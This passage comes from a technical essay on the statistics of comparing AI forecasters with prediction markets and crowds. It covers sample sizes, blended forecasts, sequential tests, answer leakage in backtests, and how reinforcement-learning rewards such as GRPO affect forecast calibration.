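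The selection may use only what was known when the forecasts were made. Henzi and Ziegel follow this rule when they compare two methods of forecasting heavy rain, keeping only the days on which at least one method gave heavy rain a chance of 50% or more. Keeping only the days on which heavy rain fell would have favoured a method that always predicted it.

The result also applies only to the selected questions. In the example, the AI's average margin is 0.0029 on the fifth of questions with the largest disagreements but 0.0009 overall. Most of the stale prices and misread questions will also be among the large disagreements, so an evaluator has to check those cases by hand.

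### Writing questions automatically

Bosse and colleagues produced their 1,499 questions in six days. They started with 2,000 news articles and a revenue forecast for each of 500 large US companies. For each of these 2,500 texts, an AI agent with web access proposed up to seven rough questions, and a second agent added precise resolution criteria. That gave 14,073 questions. Other agents then rated each question's quality, clarity and ease of resolution, and the researchers kept only questions with the top rating on all three. After they removed duplicates, about one in nine of the 14,073 was left.

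Three copies of an agent based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro later looked up the answers, and a fourth agent, based on a different model, handled the 131 questions where they disagreed. An expert forecaster checked 100 questions by hand, spending an average of 13 minutes on each. The agents got two wrong and answered two more that they should have annulled (cancelled for lack of a clear answer). From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that the agents resolve 4.9% of questions wrongly (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%). They also estimate that 3.9% of the questions need annulling (1.1% to 8.4%), compared with about 8% on Metaculus.

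Even a few wrongly resolved questions matter when margins are small. If 2% of answers are reversed at random, the AI that correctly says 70% when the market says 60% would have a measured margin of 0.0084 instead of 0.01, and a test would need about 950 questions instead of 660. Random reversals make events look closer to 50–50 than they are, which favours the less confident forecaster. If the AI correctly said 60% and the market said 70%, the same errors would slightly exaggerate the AI's advantage.

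The larger sample does help. In one experiment on 500 of the questions, an AI broke each question into smaller ones before forecasting, and its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The researchers call the improvement significant, but it appeared in only 94.4% of bootstrap samples, short of the 97.5% that a two-sided test at the 5% level requires. The research on the smaller questions also took place two days later, so it may have included extra news. If the true improvement were 0.009, a test would need about 1,550 questions for 80% power, close to the size of the full set.

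Correlation between questions limits how much evidence more questions can add. At the correlation of 0.02 within topics assumed earlier, the 1,499 questions provide about as much evidence as 330 independent ones. Doubling the set with questions on the same topics and from the same period would raise that to only about 365, and adding even more would never raise it past about 415. A second set of the same size from a new period could double the original 330.

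Questions written this way also have no market price or crowd forecast. Bosse and colleagues use theirs to compare language models with one another. To measure an excess score over people, an evaluator would have to pay forecasters to answer the same questions.

### Asking for a number

A yes/no question reduces an outcome to one of two values, even if the event produced a number. Suppose a country's monthly car sales will follow a bell curve centred on 100,000, with a standard deviation of 10,000. The AI forecasts exactly this distribution, and the baseline forecasts the same curve centred on 102,500. The AI then gives a probability of 50% that sales will exceed 100,000, and the baseline gives 60%. Showing that the AI is better takes about 800 questions of this kind.

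If both sides submit full distributions, the log score can use the probability density each gave to the actual figure, which reduces the number of questions needed to about 500. A common alternative is the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. It needs about 525 questions and is less sensitive to extreme results.

The gain is larger if the yes/no question has a badly placed threshold. For example, sales have a 2% chance of exceeding 120,000, so a test with that threshold would take about 2,300 questions. A numeric question also shows whether a forecaster's range is too narrow or too wide, which a question about the midpoint cannot.

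One sales figure is still one event, however the evaluator scores it. The gain in the first case is only a factor of 1.6, which doesn't solve the problem of small margins. Both sides also have to supply a full distribution, and a market provides one only if it trades contracts on many thresholds.

### Testing a blend of the AI and the market

An AI can be useful without beating the market if it adds information that the price lacks. To test this, an evaluator can move the market price part of the way towards the AI's forecast and check whether the result is more accurate than the price alone.

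With independent errors of five points for the market and four for the AI, the most accurate blend gives the AI a weight of 25/(25 + 16), or 61%. Its typical error is 3.1 points, so its expected margin over the market is 0.0025 − 0.00098 = 0.0015. The blend is also closer to the market than the AI is, with a typical gap of 3.9 points instead of 6.4, which means less noise. Near 50%, the count is

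n = 7.85 × 0.0015 / 0.0015² ≈ 5,200.

The direct comparison needs about 40,000. Smaller weights reduce the count further, as the next table shows for the same AI and market.

| Weight on the AI | Expected margin over the market | Questions for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0005 | 1,500 |
| 50% | 0.0015 | 3,700 |
| 61% | 0.0015 | 5,200 |
| 100% (AI alone) | 0.0009 | 40,000 |

A blend that gives the AI's forecast only 10% of the weight is much less useful than the best blend, but it is much easier to distinguish from the market. Moving the forecast slightly from the market price towards the AI's uses the AI's information while adding very little of its error. Testing this blend is then nearly the same as using a trading record to check whether the truth tends to lie on the AI's side of the price.

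As with trading profits, an AI can pass this test and still be less accurate than the market. An AI with ten-point errors would get a weight of 20% in the best blend. The gain from blending also depends on how independent the errors are. If the AI's only error is four points that it shares with the market, the best blend is the AI alone, and the test needs the same 8,700 questions as the direct comparison.

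*AIA Forecaster* reports such a test on two sets of past questions. The researchers found the blending weight that gave the lowest Brier score, then scored the blend on each question using a weight fitted to the other questions.

| Question set | AI | Market | Blend | Weight on the AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily traded markets (1,610 questions) | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) |
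| ForecastBench market questions (76) | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) |

On the heavily traded markets, the AI was less accurate than the price, but the blend was more accurate than either. The interval for the AI's weight in the blend excludes zero, which is fairly good evidence that the AI added information. The 1,610 questions come from only 322 markets, so an interval that treated them as independent would be too narrow. The published interval seems wide enough, because it is close to the roughly ±0.17 that 322 independent markets would give if the AI and the market typically disagreed by about 21 points, as the scores imply. Some doubt remains because this was a backtest, and leaked news would also give the AI some weight.

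On the ForecastBench questions, the blend did slightly worse than the AI alone, and the researchers conclude that the market price added nothing. Seventy-six questions are too few to show that, since the interval for the market's weight extends to 0.58. The AI's score of 0.075 also matches its score when it could see the market price, so the blend may have used forecasts that already contained the market's information.

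The evaluator has to fix the weight in advance or fit it on other questions. If the weight is fitted to the same questions, the blend can never look worse than the market, because a weight of zero reproduces the market's forecast.

### Scoring against a later price

An outcome is either 0 or 1, but a market price usually moves much less over a week. Scoring both forecasts against next week's price would therefore remove most of the noise, and the evaluator wouldn't have to wait for the event.

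Suppose the market price is 60%, the AI correctly forecasts 70%, and next week's price has a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Scoring both forecasts against next week's price instead of the outcome leaves the AI's expected margin at 0.01 per question but reduces the margin's standard deviation from 0.092 to 0.02, so the test needs about 30 questions instead of 660.

That figure depends on the market price moving all the way to the AI's forecast. If the price rises only to 65% on average, it is halfway between the two forecasts, and the AI's expected margin is zero. If it rises only to 62%, the AI appears worse than the market, even though its forecasts are exactly right. The method therefore gives an AI no credit for being right where the market price stays wrong.

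An evaluator can instead test whether prices tend to move towards the AI's forecasts. If prices rose from 60% to 62% on average, with the same ten-point noise, this would take about 200 questions. A positive result would show that the AI had information before the market did, but not that it was more accurate. The AI's forecasts must stay private, because traders who follow them would push prices the same way. Prices on different questions also respond to the same news, so the questions are still correlated.

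*AIA Forecaster* measured the value of web search by scoring 1,750 forecasts on open markets against the current price. The average squared gap between forecast and price rose from 0.0522 with search to 0.0910 without it. This comparison could not show that the system beat the market, because copying the price would have given a perfect score of zero.

### Tests for leaderboards that people check every night

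Stopping an ordinary test at the first significant result inflates its false-positive rate, and a leaderboard that updates every night gives people many chances to do so. Henzi and Ziegel's solution is to treat the test as a series of bets against the claim that the market is at least as accurate as the AI. With the Brier score, it works as follows:

1. Start with a capital of 1.
2. For each question, find the midpoint between the two forecasts. If the market says 60% and the AI says 70%, it is 65%.
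3. Before the outcome is known, choose a probability between the midpoint and the AI's forecast. Halfway between them is 67.5%.
4. If the event happens, multiply the capital by 67.5/65, or 1.038. If it doesn't, multiply it by 32.5/35, or 0.929.
5. Reject the claim as soon as the capital reaches 20.

If the true chance is exactly 65%, the two forecasts are equally good and the bet is fair: 0.65 × 1.038 + 0.35 × 0.929 = 1. If the true chance is lower, the market is better and the bet loses money on average. So if the market is at least as good on every question, the capital can grow only by luck. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, by the same reasoning as for the $35 Kalshi account. This keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5%, however often the evaluator checks.

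This freedom lowers the test's power. If the AI's 70% is correct, the capital reaches 20 within about 650 questions half the time and within about 950 questions 80% of the time. A one-sided test at a fixed date would need about 520 questions for 80% power.

The test can also reject when the AI is better on only some questions, because the claim under test is that the market is at least as good on every question. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, give the example of a forecaster who is slightly better than a rival every Sunday and much worse on all other days. A powerful test of this kind would eventually reject the claim that the rival is always at least as good, even though the rival is clearly better overall.

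Choe and Ramdas test the average score difference instead. After every question, they recalculate an interval for the average so far, producing a series of intervals called a confidence sequence. With 95% probability, all the intervals contain the true average, so an evaluator can stop whenever one excludes zero. For scores with a known noise level, one of their formulas gives an interval that is at best about 55% wider than an ordinary one, so getting the same precision would take about 2.4 times as many questions.

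They applied the method to 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing bookmakers' odds with the forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight. The odds had the better Brier score, with an interval of 0.0006 to 0.0027 for the difference. It took around 10,000 games for the interval to stay above zero.

The main results require scores with fixed upper and lower limits, which the Brier score has but the log score doesn't. Metaculus's limits on probabilities keep head-to-head scores between about −690 and 690, but a range that large would make the intervals very wide in small samples. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends Choe and Ramdas's approach from two forecasters to many, giving a running list of those that could still be the best.

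Forecasting tournaments pose a harder problem because many questions are open at once, while the simple betting test assumes that each question resolves before the next forecast is made. When forecasts look several steps ahead, Henzi and Ziegel split them into sequences that don't overlap and average the capital from each, which lowers the test's power further. Choe and Ramdas describe finding a good confidence sequence for such forecasts as an unsolved problem.

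### Pooling evidence across questions and forecasters

A pooled model estimates all the forecasters' skills together instead of one at a time. An item-response model, which comes from educational testing, gives each forecaster an ability and each question a difficulty. It can also estimate how well each question separates strong forecasters from weak ones, called the question's discrimination, and it gives more weight to questions that do this well. The model can compare forecasters who answered different questions.

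Pooling also corrects the winner's exaggerated lead. If the bots' true skills have a standard deviation of one point and each measured score has a standard error of 1.8, only about a quarter of the variation between measured scores reflects skill. The model would then shrink a 4.5-point lead over the average to about 1.1 points. If the true skills had a standard deviation of three points, it would shrink the lead only to about 3.3.

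However, adding forecasters does not add outcomes. If 500 bots answer the same 99 questions, there are still only 99 outcomes. A surprising outcome can make a question seem to separate good forecasters from bad ones when those who scored well on it were only lucky. A statistical model that treats the 49,500 scores as independent would greatly understate the uncertainty in its estimates.

For a single AI and a single baseline, pooling helps only if it brings in evidence from elsewhere, such as an earlier season. Metaculus's bot team trailed the Pros by 20 points in Q2 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Pooling the two results under the assumption that the gap changes by about two points between seasons would give an estimated gap of 3.6 points. The earlier season would add as much evidence as about 14 more questions, but the assumption was probably wrong because the bots had improved much faster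 than that, in which case pooling would mostly have added bias.

### Backtests and leaked answers

Backtests offer the largest samples because thousands of questions have already resolved, but leaked answers favour the AI over the market and are hard to prevent.

Paleka and colleagues describe several kinds of leak besides the early resolutions above. Search engines often misdate pages. For example, a search limited to January to September 2024 returned a page that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. The ranking of results can also leak information, even when the pages are old. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned pages about US politics, though the date became politically famous only in 2021.

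A model's stated training cutoff is not reliable either. OpenAI's GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023, and its first response showed no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers' prompt gave the cutoff as November, the model produced the correct date, 15 November. The researchers acknowledge that this could have been a guess, because a visit was already under discussion in October. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff or using only questions that resolved after the model's release.

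A different problem with questions written from later news is that their answers can be easy to guess, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. In one such dataset, by Dai and colleagues, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes/no questions right. One question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

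A leak does not have to reveal the whole answer to distort the score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model it as a pull that moves the honest forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome. The remaining error is 1 − w times as large, so the Brier score falls by a share of

1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w).

A pull of one half, which moves each forecast halfway to the outcome, removes 75% of the Brier score. If an AI would score 0.15 without leakage, a pull of only 3.4% on every question improves its score by 0.01, which equals the advantage of the AI that correctly forecasts 70% when the market is at 60%. Leakage of this kind also adds hardly any noise, because it moves every forecast towards what happened. A larger backtest would therefore make the false advantage look more certain.

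Researchers often check for leakage by comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised an answer. Relative to the crowd, four of the five still did better on the older questions, by 0.044 to 0.061, which researchers using the usual check would take for leakage. Zhang and Stadie attribute the difference to models knowing more about the period close to their cutoff. Leakage and this greater knowledge produce the same pattern, and more questions of the same kind cannot separate them.

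The researchers propose two better checks for models that have no search tool. One looks for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, since memorised answers stop there while the model's other knowledge should become less useful gradually. The other compares how the model's scores change over time with those of a second model that cannot have seen any of the answers. This works only if, without leakage, both models' accuracy would change over time in the same way. With these checks, the researchers found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five models that the usual comparison would have flagged. They found one case elsewhere that appeared to be leakage.

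The checks are also noisy. With 500 questions on each side of the cutoff and a standard deviation of 0.1 per question, even a simple comparison would reliably detect only a jump of about 0.018 or more. A leak that improves the AI's score by 0.01 could easily go undetected, even if it accounts for the AI's entire lead over the market.

| Design | Gain in the examples above | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
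| Choosing large disagreements | 12,000 resolved questions instead of 40,000 | The selection uses only what was known at forecast time |
| Writing questions automatically | 1,499 questions in six days | Few wrong answers and many unrelated events |
| Asking for a number | 500 questions instead of 800 | Both sides forecast a full distribution |
| Testing a blend | 5,200 questions instead of 40,000 | The weight is fixed in advance and the errors are largely independent |
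| Scoring against a later price | 30 questions instead of 660 | The market comes round to the AI's view for reasons other than the AI's forecasts |
| Sequential tests | Valid on any night, but 950 questions instead of 520 | Each question resolves before the next forecast |
| Pooled models | 14 extra questions' worth of evidence | Skill carries over between seasons as the model expects |
| Backtests | Thousands of outcomes without waiting | No answers leak through training data, search or question selection |

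## The excess score as a training reward

Developers use resolved questions to train forecasters as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a numerical reward, and the training software makes attempts with higher rewards more likely. The reward can be the forecast's Brier score with its sign reversed. With the most common training methods, using the excess score instead has the same effect, even though it directly measures how much the forecaster beats the market. Outcome noise makes a small advantage hard to learn, just as it makes one hard to detect.

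### One training step

Training on a question works as follows:

1. The model answers the question several times. Its reasoning is partly random, so the forecasts differ.
2. After the question resolves, the software scores each forecast.
3. It subtracts the group's average reward from each forecast's reward. Researchers call the difference the advantage.
4. It makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, by an amount that depends on the size of the advantage.

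This is the core of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training on mathematics problems. Suppose the market price is 60%, the true chance is 70%, and the model's four forecasts are 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%.

| Forecast | Raw reward if the event happens | Excess score if it happens | Advantage if it happens | Advantage if it does not | Average advantage |
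|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.09 | −0.115 | +0.185 | −0.025 |
| 60% | −0.16 | 0 | −0.025 | +0.075 | +0.005 |
| 70% | −0.09 | +0.07 | +0.045 | −0.055 | +0.015 |
| 80% | −0.04 | +0.12 | +0.095 | −0.205 | +0.005 |

Both rewards give the same advantages. If the event happens, the 70% forecast has a raw reward of −0.09 and the group averages −0.135, a difference of 0.045. Its excess score is 0.07 and the group averages 0.025, which is also a difference of 0.045. The market has only one score on the question, so subtracting it shifts every reward and the group's average by the same amount.

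Some methods don't compare a group of answers. With these, the market's score cancels only on average. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, give the standard formula, in which the software can subtract any number that doesn't depend on the model's answer without changing the expected update. If π(x) is the probability that the model gives answer x, adding a constant c to every reward changes the expected update by

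c × Σ π(x)∇log π(x) = c × Σ ∇π(x) = c × ∇1 = 0,

where ∇ is the rate of change as the model's parameters change. The probabilities always add up to 1, so they can't all rise together. The market's score depends on the outcome but not on the model's answer, so it counts as a constant.

Subtracting the market's score doesn't change the order of models on a leaderboard either. In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research ranked language models on 25 rounds of ForecastBench, using about 371,000 forecasts. Ranking by Brier score and by excess score over the market gave the same order in every round. Subtracting the market's score therefore doesn't favour models with information that the market price lacks, whether in a ranking or in training.

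### When subtracting the baseline helps

If the software samples only one answer per question, there is no group average to subtract from the reward. If the model correctly forecasts 70%, its raw reward is −0.09 when the event happens and −0.49 when it doesn't, so the update makes this answer less likely either way. The method works on average only because worse answers receive larger penalties. The excess score over a market at 60% is closer to zero, at +0.07 when the event happens and −0.13 when it doesn't.

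The noise in the update depends roughly on the average squared reward. Subtracting the market's score lowers this average from 0.078 to 0.0085, while subtracting the model's expected reward of −0.21 would lower it only to 0.034. The expected reward is the same whichever way the event turns out, but the market's score rises and falls with the model's. Here, subtracting the market's score makes training more efficient, although it doesn't change what the model learns on average.

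The excess score also helps when the software compares rewards across different questions. A poor forecast on an easy question usually scores better than a perfect forecast of 50%, so if the software subtracted the average reward of both questions, it would usually reinforce the poor forecast and discourage the perfect one. These mistakes cancel over many questions, but they add noise that the excess score mostly removes. For the same reason, the excess score makes it easier for a developer to track a model's progress when the difficulty of the training questions changes.

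### Rewards that change the best forecast

Subtracting the market's score is harmless, but other ways of rewarding an AI for beating the market can distort its forecasts. Suppose the reward is 1 for a better score than the market's and 0 for a worse one. A forecast above the market price earns 1 if the event happens, and a forecast below it earns 1 if the event doesn't, so the AI does best by forecasting above the price whenever the event is more likely than not. If the price is 60% and the true chance is 55%, a forecast of 61% earns the reward 55% of the time, while the correct forecast of 55% earns it only 45% of the time.

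Limiting large losses can be worse. Suppose the market price and the true chance are both 60%, and the trainer counts every excess score below −0.10 as −0.10. Copying the market scores zero. A forecast of 100% scores an average of 0.056, and a forecast of 0% scores 0.084, because a very bad forecast now loses no more than a slightly bad one.

Betting profits also distort forecasts. A bet of fixed size rewards only the choice of side. If the stake is proportional to the AI's disagreement with the price, the average profit is (a − m)(p − m), which keeps growing as the forecast a moves further from the market price m towards the side of the true chance p. The best forecast is then always 0% or 100%. The excess Brier score avoids this, as we can see by rewriting it as

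2(a − m)(o − m) − (a − m)².

Here o is the outcome, and the first term is the profit on a bet of size 2(a − m). The second term penalizes disagreement, which makes the true chance the best forecast. Kelly betting doesn't need such a penalty if the reward is the logarithm of the account's growth, because that logarithm equals the excess log score.

A developer might instead reward the accuracy of a blend of the AI's forecast and the market price. Suppose the blend weights the two equally, the market price is 60% and the true chance is 70%. The AI would then maximize its expected reward by forecasting 80%, which brings the blend to 70% but is ten points above the true chance.

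Question weights are safe if they depend only on what was known at forecast time. A trainer can, for instance, give more weight to questions with a market price near 50%, and the honest forecast remains the best one on each question. Weights that depend on the outcome can make a dishonest forecast the best one. Suppose a trainer doubles the weight of questions on which the market favoured the wrong side. If the market price is 60% and the true chance is 70%, the cases in which the event doesn't happen count twice, and the best forecast falls from 70% to 54%.

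### Why dividing by the standard deviation causes overconfidence

One step in standard GRPO has the same fault. After subtracting the group's average reward, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to keep updates similar in size. In the example with four forecasts, the standard deviation is 0.079 if the event happens and 0.146 if it doesn't. Dividing by the smaller number gives extra weight to cases in which the event happens. The average advantage becomes 0.42 for the forecast of 80% and 0.29 for the correct forecast of 70%, so training favours the wrong forecast.

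The effect then feeds on itself. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive the forecast that training favours after this division. For a yes/no question on which the model's forecasts are all close to a, it is approximately

pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)).

If the true chance is 70% and the forecasts are already near 70%, training pulls them towards 84%. Once they reach 84%, it pulls them towards 93%, and so on towards certainty.

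Bereket and Leskovec showed this with 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true chance. With the division, the model learned to give 1%, the lowest available probability, in categories with a true chance below 50%, and 99%, the highest, in the others. Its stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. The model favoured the right side on 75% of events in both cases, so a developer who tracked only this measure of accuracy would have missed the problem.

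Real forecasting questions give similar results. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) found that 39.3% of a model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90% after standard GRPO, compared with 7.9% after GRPO without the division. According to *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), when there are only two answers per question, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. Training then depends only on which forecast scored better, as with the win-or-lose reward.

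### How much a model can learn from one outcome

The Brier reward is −(a − o)². Its slope with respect to the forecast is 2(o − a), which is the push that an outcome gives the forecast. This push averages 2(p − a), which points towards the true chance, and its standard deviation is 2√(p(1 − p)), so neither its average nor its spread depends on the market price.

Suppose a model forecasts 50% and the true chance is 55%. One question pushes the forecast by +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't. The average push is 0.10 upwards and the standard deviation is about 1, so the ratio of signal to noise is 0.1. One question moves the forecast in the right direction only 55% of the time.

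By the earlier sample-size formula, about 780 independent questions with this error are enough to detect the upward push with 80% power. An evaluator would need about 3,100 to show that the corrected forecast scores better than the old one. Training can therefore correct an error even when the same questions are too few to confirm the improvement.

Sampling more forecasts on one question doesn't reduce the outcome noise, because the forecasts all share the same outcome. In the table of four forecasts, training favours 50% if the event doesn't happen, though the true chance is 70%. With a thousand forecasts, it would still favour low forecasts. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 2,100 Polymarket questions with eight attempts at each, so the nearly 17,000 forecasts shared only about 2,100 outcomes.

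Asking the same question on several dates doesn't add outcomes either, but it can still help. Ye and colleagues trained a model on 3,965 combinations of event and date from 1,028 events. On 230 later events, its Brier score was 0.626 (95% interval 0.574 to 0.677), compared with 0.668 (0.619 to 0.714) for a version trained on one date per event. Both scores are on Brier's doubled scale. The model probably benefited from practising with both early and late evidence.

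Training works best on errors that many questions share, such as general overconfidence. A misunderstanding of one country's politics affects few questions, so training has few chances to correct it. Ye and colleagues tested what their model had learned by giving the trained and untrained versions the same articles. With the articles the untrained model had found, training improved the score from 0.702 to 0.642. Switching to the articles the trained model had found improved it further, to 0.628. About four-fifths of the gain came from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately, and the rest from better searches.

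Learning to beat a market takes more questions. Suppose the market is five points too low on a recognisable kind of question that makes up a tenth of the training set. Getting 780 examples of that kind would take 7,800 resolved questions, about as many as the larger training sets contain. If the market's errors follow no pattern that the model can recognise, the model can't learn to correct them, however many questions it trains on.

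### Using the market price as a target

A trainer can avoid most of the outcome noise by rewarding the model for matching the market price. If the price is typically five percentage points from the true chance, its average squared error is 0.0025. For an event with a true chance of 50%, the outcome has a variance of 0.25, which is a hundred times larger. One price then estimates the true chance about as accurately as the average of a hundred independent outcomes of the same event. The trainer also doesn't have to wait for the question to resolve.

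But this reward is highest when the model copies the market, and a perfect copy has an excess score of zero. The model also learns any error that the market makes consistently. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu et al. (2026) write that choosing between outcomes and prices will "trade variance for bias". If the market is two points too high on a whole class of questions, a model trained on prices will learn that error however many questions it sees. The noise in outcomes averages out, and after about 620 questions outcomes give a better estimate of the true frequency in that class.

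Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, compared the two kinds of target in a simulation. He used school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage chance. One model trained on the exact answers. Others trained only on a random result for each problem, which was 100 with that chance and 0 otherwise. Another model was rewarded only for formatting its answers correctly. After 512 examples, the model trained on exact answers was right about 75% of the time, and the model rewarded only for formatting was right about 67.5% of the time. The models trained on random results averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs, so their noisy rewards had probably done slight harm.

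Levy then trained small models to match prices on the 512 most heavily traded Polymarket questions. On the last 128, the smallest model's average log score, calculated as if the market price were the true probability, improved from −1.66 to −0.42. The much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62. These scores measure agreement with the market, so they can't show that any model was more accurate than the price.

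When Levy used real outcomes instead, his models ended up answering 50% to everything. He now considers his outcome-based results weaker because he used GRPO with the standard-deviation division. That division normally pushes forecasts towards 0% or 100%, so it doesn't obviously explain why the models settled at 50%. Other researchers have trained models successfully on outcomes, which suggests outcome noise alone doesn't prevent learning.

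Metaculus found that making a model agree more closely with a crowd may not make it more accurate. It tuned a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to bring the model's forecasts closer to the Community Prediction. The tuned prompt did so, but over about 350 questions in the live fall 2025 tournament it averaged 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the original. If the two versions typically disagreed by ten percentage points, the standard error of the difference in average scores would be about 1.1 points. Bad luck could therefore explain the tuned prompt's lower score, but the tuning brought no visible benefit.

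### Gains over the untrained model and gains over the market

Turtel and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, and Afifi and colleagues all use the plain Brier score as the reward and compare their models with a market or crowd only after training. The models improve with training but remain well behind the market or crowd.

Turtel and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 that a language model generated. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven runs had a Brier score of 0.190 (95% interval 0.178 to 0.203). The untrained model scored 0.215, OpenAI's larger o1 scored 0.202, and the market scored 0.151. The trained model's gain over the untrained model and its remaining gap to the market were both significant at the 0.1% level. Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the market.

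A version trained on only the 10,000 Polymarket questions had scored 0.199 in single runs. The final system had more training data and averaged seven forecasts, so the comparison can't show which change helped.

The results were more favourable in simulated trading, where the trained model bought one share per question at the market price plus one cent and made $52 on stakes of $433. If the questions were independent, luck would typically move the total by about $14, so this is fairly strong evidence that the forecasts contained information missing from the prices. But o1 made $39, and even the untrained model made a profit, so some of the money may have come from out-of-date prices or leaked news instead of training. The questions were also not all independent, since some were about whether the temperature in a city would fall within a narrow range on a given day.

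Afifi and colleagues say that their model finished ahead of every leading model they tested. Its Brier score on 265 questions was 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. If the two models typically disagreed by ten percentage points, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be up to 0.006, three times the difference itself. Both would have done slightly better by answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25. The questions were harder than usual because the researchers had left out those with prices below 10% or above 90%, but useful forecasts were still possible, since the crowd scored 0.189.

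Their model had no access to the market price. When the researchers provided it, all the models they tested scored between 0.186 and 0.215, and none reliably beat the crowd. Without the price, each model's score was worse by 0.04 to 0.075, several times more than any effect of training that they measured.

Ye and colleagues' model improved from 0.731 to 0.626, and its log score also rose. Before training, it trailed the crowd by about 73 head-to-head points, as far behind as a forecaster who gives every possible answer the same probability. After training, it trailed by 40 points, with a 95% interval of 30 to 50.

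| Study | Training questions | Test questions | Brier score before and after training | Remaining gap to the market or crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 110,000 | 1,265 | 0.215 to 0.190 | 0.039 |
| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 | 265 | 0.254 after training | 0.065 |
| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 | 230 | 0.731 to 0.626 (doubled scale) | 40 head-to-head points |

Other projects compare their models mainly with other language models. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the startup Mantic trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions with the Brier reward. On Metaculus questions from spring 2025, the model's Baseline score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 out of 100, slightly above the leading general models. This gain equals about 5 head-to-head points per question over the untrained model. The post doesn't include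 an interval for this gain or a comparison with a market or crowd.

Mantic's trained model may be more useful combined with other models than alone. The best mix of five forecasts took two from it and one each from three other models, because its errors differed from theirs. If Mantic chose the mix on the same questions it used to score it, the mix would look better than it is.

The OpenForecaster project trained models on questions written from daily news. An early version with 8 billion parameters, described in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, matched gpt-oss-120b. *Curating the Future* reports that training on the unfiltered questions made forecasts worse. When Ye and colleagues applied the project's method to their own model, its Brier score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on their 230 events but improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on another set of 343. Lightning Rod's Foresight-32B,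 which also learned from past outcomes, scored 0.179 on Metaculus questions that it had not trained on, compared with 0.211 for the much larger Qwen3-235B. This comparison with another language model doesn't show an advantage over a crowd.

Some of these gains might not require reinforcement learning. Metaculus found that a simple statistical correction for over- or underconfidence improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes/no questions, nearly two-thirds of the gain that Turtel and colleagues got from training. The questions and models differ, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Xu et al. recommend testing both methods with the same model, data and computing budget, which would show how much reinforcement learning adds.

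### Choosing a checkpoint

During training, developers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and later choose one to use. More training doesn't always help, so they usually compare the checkpoints on a separate set of validation questions. This comparison needs as many questions as any other comparison between forecasters.

Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a guide for developers, reports the scores of nine checkpoints on 256 validation questions. The scores below are for Qwen3.8-27B. Each is 1 minus the average Brier score, so higher is better.

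| Training step | 0 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 | 80 | 96 | 112 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.800 | 0.817 | 0.821 | 0.822 | 0.826 | 0.820 | 0.807 | 0.829 | 0.829 |

If two checkpoints' forecasts typically differ by ten percentage points, the standard error of the difference between their scores is at most about 0.006 on 256 independent questions. The total gain of 0.030 is about five times that, so the training probably worked. The difference between steps 64 and 128 is only 0.003, and detecting a true difference of that size could take about 7,700 questions, or 1,900 if the forecasts typically differed by five points. Many of the validation questions concern different possible outcomes of the same event, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would.

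Subtracting the market's score doesn't help to compare checkpoints, because they all answer the same questions and the market's score cancels again. Subtracting it would help if a developer tested each day's checkpoint on that day's new questions, since some days' questions are harder than others.

Choosing the checkpoint with the best score also exaggerates that score, by about 0.007 if all nine were equally accurate and typically disagreed by ten points. Picking the wrong one of two nearly equal checkpoints barely reduces accuracy, but the developer should measure the chosen checkpoint's accuracy on new questions. Ye and colleagues chose checkpoints on events that closed in January and February 2026 and tested them on events from March to May.

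### Slow and correlated outcomes

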